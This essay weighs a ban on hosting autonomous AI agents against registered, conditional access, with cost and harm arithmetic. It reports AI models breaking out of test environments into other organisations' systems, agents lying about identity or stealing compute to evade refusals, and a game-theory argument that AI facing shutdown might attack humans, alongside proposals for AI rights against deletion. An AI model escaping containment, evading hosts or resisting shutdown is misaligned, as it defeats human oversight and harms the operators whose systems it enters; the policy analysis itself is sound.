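A ban limits the scale at which unaffiliated agents can operate, because agents that mainstream hosts refuse have to compete for the remaining machines, which would support few large models. Under conditional access, registered agents could rent as much computing as they could afford. A cap on the compute linked to each sponsor would narrow this difference, but a developer could get around the cap by recruiting more sponsors.

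A ban would also deny income to people who release agents. Qu and colleagues describe a "taxation" model, in which each copy keeps a private wallet and sends part of any surplus above a set balance to a wallet it shares with the developer. If 1,000 copies each made $5 a day after costs and sent half, the developer would receive $2,500 a day without further work. A ban that raised each copy's costs by $5 a day would end that income and remove much of the reason for launching the copies. It would have less effect on someone releasing an agent as an experiment or to cause damage. Sponsor liability would let the developer keep the money, but only if they accepted responsibility for what the copies did.

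Hosts would have a clearer duty under a ban. They would have to check whether an answerable person existed and refuse the customer if not. Under a system of conditions, they might also have to check that a registration was current, an insurance policy covered the right risks and a sponsor was solvent. A central register could automate much of this checking. It could also give hosts a protection they would lack under a ban alone, if the law said they could not be fined for serving an agent after checking that its registration was valid.

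Perhaps the best argument for a ban is that a government can refuse a service to a few experimental agents more easily than it can later withdraw it from thousands that businesses depend on. Agents have already reached systems where nobody expected them. Besides the OpenAI incident, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. However, like OpenAI's agents, these models all had a company responsible for them.

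If an early ban drives agents off ordinary hosts while they are still weak, regulators also lose the chance to learn how the agents behave and which access conditions work. A temporary ban with a fixed review date is therefore easier to defend than a permanent one.

### The agents that leave first

Opponents of a ban argue that it would remove the wrong agents. An agent programmed to respect a host's terms stops when the host refuses it, but the least cooperative agents keep running by lying about their identity or stealing computing. The visible market therefore loses agents that would have obeyed other rules.

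In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a theory of why refusal might also change how agents behave. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as humans at most economically valuable work and have goals that differ from ours. Current law would treat such a system as property, and its owner would want to shut it down or reprogram it. Threatening further punishment would do little to deter the system, because it already expects to lose everything.

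They model this as a game. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this, because humans would have to give something up to grant it and would be tempted to withdraw it. They propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans might, for example, supply computing power in return for medical research. Many small trades could be worth more to both sides than one attack, and a system that owns property has something a court can take away.

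The same reasoning applies to hosting. If every lawful host refuses an agent however it behaves, the agent loses nothing by using a false name, whereas it could lose its access if hosts rented it a server for as long as it followed the rules. Arbel and colleagues similarly expect that capable agents without a lawful way to acquire resources would turn to less visible ones.

The theory doesn't fit today's small agents well. Its payoffs are invented, and a forgotten program that sells blog posts doesn't weigh cooperation against war. But the people who build and release agents do respond to incentives, and they too have less reason to keep their agents visible if providers always refuse agents that are honest about what they are.

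Supporters of a ban can reply that the worst agents wouldn't register. If an agent can earn more from fraud than from lawful work, it gains nothing by registering. Hosts would have to find and refuse these agents under either policy, so access on conditions has no obvious advantage against them. Such access could also help a dangerous agent grow by letting it earn money lawfully and spend it on copies, weapons or political influence.

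Salib and Goldstein take that danger seriously. They argue that weak systems would remain controllable even with rights, and that rights would not restrain an overwhelmingly powerful one. For systems in between, they think conflict is likely without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. The delay could still make it worse if the AI grew stronger in the meantime. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to log how the AI uses its compute. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

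This answer relies heavily on the assumption that conflict would otherwise be likely. Salib and Goldstein also concede that rights could be hard to reverse once AI systems are part of everyday life, though they would still rather grant rights too early than too late. A hosting rule could instead use a licence that expires every year, which gives an agent something to lose without giving it a permanent right.

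### When fewer agents do as much harm

Suppose 100 agents cause an average of $10 of harm each per day, or $1,000 in total, and a ban halves their number. The total daily harm after the ban depends on the average harm caused by the 50 that remain.

| Average harm per remaining agent | Total harm a day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $500 | −50% |
| $15 | $750 | −25% |
| $20 | $1,000 | None |
| $25 | $1,250 | +25% |

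If a ban halves the number of agents but the average harm per agent doubles, total harm is unchanged. The more agents a ban removes, the more average harm would have to rise to offset it. If only a fifth of the agents remained, average harm would have to rise fivefold.

Average harm per agent can rise just because the mildest agents leave, as in the earlier example of 90 agents that sell blog posts and ten that commit fraud. If each seller causes $1 of harm a day and each fraudster causes $100, the total is $1,090. If a ban removes 50 sellers and no fraudsters, the average nearly doubles, from $10.90 to $20.80, but the total falls slightly, to $1,040. Because every agent removed was doing some harm, this selection effect alone may mean that a ban achieves little, but it can't increase total harm.

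Total harm can rise only if some of the remaining agents become more harmful or new ones appear. In this example, if one of the 40 remaining sellers turned to fraud, it would add $99 a day, almost twice what the ban had saved. But if the ban also stopped one fraudster, that would save $100 and offset that increase. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to how many seriously harmful agents a ban stops or creates than to the total number of agents.

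If those 50 sellers had registered instead of leaving, their $50 of harm would have continued, but investigators would have known who owned them. Registration would be the better policy in this example if it kept even one seller from turning to fraud. It would be the worse policy if lawful access encouraged many new launches, or if fraudsters could register through nominees and appear trustworthy.

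Stopping an agent also may not stop the harm it has started. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes an agent that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract may be impossible to delete, so it could keep taking victims' money after a host shuts down the agent. Unlike a ban on hosting, a required deposit or insurance policy could compensate some of the victims.

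### Wen's case for openness

Sigil Wen, who started the Automaton project, gives a different reason for letting agents run. He says it is safer to develop them in public, where a community can watch, than in private. He stands to benefit if they are allowed to run, since he is building the service where these agents buy computing, although TBPN Digest reported in February 2026 that the project had no announced funding or corporate entity.

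Openness has some value, since Hu and Rong could study Spore.fun only because its agents acted in public. But publishing an agent's code doesn't reveal what each copy does, and anyone can download the code and run it where nobody is watching. Wen himself explained that successful agents don't advertise how they make money. Access on conditions could make openness an obligation by requiring agents to keep logs and share them with investigators.

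### Foreign cooperation

Both a ban and a register would be weaker if other countries ignored them. Governments have some control over businesses that exchange or accept cryptocurrency, but Marino and Juels point out that users can get around it through exchanges with poor identity checks or through mixing services. An agent could keep a small registered wallet for inspection and a larger one elsewhere.

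Registration may be easier than a ban for other countries to accept, because a shared register would let foreign hosts keep paying customers that have a valid certificate. Arbel and colleagues suggest mutual recognition, much as countries already recognise each other's companies. Some countries might sell registrations without checking the owners, as many firms have been willing to do when setting up shell companies, so governments would need to be able to reject certificates from those countries.

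### Costs to journalists, small hosts and wrongly suspended customers

A journalist receiving leaked documents, or a dissident criticising a government, may need a server that nobody can trace to them. An identity check creates a record that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a credit card: the shop sees that the card is valid, while the bank knows whose it is. A host could likewise accept a certificate that doesn't name the customer. The certificate would protect the customer from a careless host, but not from a government that can force the issuer to reveal the name. A public list of owners would expose these customers, so the register would have to keep some names confidential.

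Hosts could leave one service open to anonymous customers: hosting for fixed web pages, which can't run an agent because it doesn't let customers run programs. This would be enough for a dissident's blog, but not for a newsroom's system for receiving files. A press-freedom group could sponsor the newsroom's system and take responsibility for it without giving the host the journalist's name, though the group would then become a target for pressure.

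Small hosts would pay more per customer for checks than large hosts would. Suppose a checking programme costs $40,000 a year to run, plus $2 for each customer. A host with a million customers would pay $2.04 per customer, while one with 2,000 would pay $22. If the small host charged each customer $5 a month, the checks would take more than a third of its revenue. A shared service could spread the fixed cost across many hosts. Without one, some small hosts would probably close or sell to larger rivals, leaving anonymous customers with fewer hosts to choose from.

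Wrongful suspensions could cost as much as the harm a ban prevents. In the earlier example of a host with a million customers, about 500 ordinary customers and 90 agents remained flagged after an automated request for identification. If each of those customers lost $100 a day, a three-day suspension would cost them $150,000 and a week would cost $350,000. If the 90 agents each caused $10 of harm a day, stopping them would prevent about $330,000 of harm a year. Many customers would lose less than this, and some agents would do far more damage, but the example shows that a ban's net benefit can depend heavily on how quickly the host restores service.

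The law could require hosts to warn a customer before suspension unless an attack was under way, and to have a person review any appeal within a day. It could also make hosts pay for long, unjustified suspensions. Defining hosts' duties precisely would also help, because vague duties led companies to drop lawful services after FOSTA.

### The agents' own interests

Some writers ask whether refusing computing to an agent could wrong the agent itself. A narrower legal question is whether AI rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system, as critics of those rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law already permits temporary limits on people's liberty for public safety, such as quarantine. They argue that suspending a system while saving its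 weights and current state could be lawful on similar grounds, even if the AI had a right to continued existence, but that permanently deleting it would be harder to justify.

Alexander and Simon do not think that current language models qualify for such rights, and they don't advocate building systems that would. They say AI-run companies raise no similar problem, because a state can dissolve a company it has created. If their view is right, pausing a machine and keeping its disk is more defensible than erasing the disk, though a system with rights might be entitled to have its data kept for much longer.

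Salib and Goldstein do not base their proposal on AI welfare, because philosophers disagree about which beings matter morally and scientists about what produces consciousness, whereas anyone can observe how a system behaves. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise treats legal status as a practical way to organise liability and assets, and notes that companies have this status without being conscious.

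*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that AI systems should own their weights and the compute they need to exist, as a right nobody could take away. A hosting ban would violate that right for any system that had it. The proposal leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count copies. If every copy qualified, an agent could gain rights to more compute just by copying itself.
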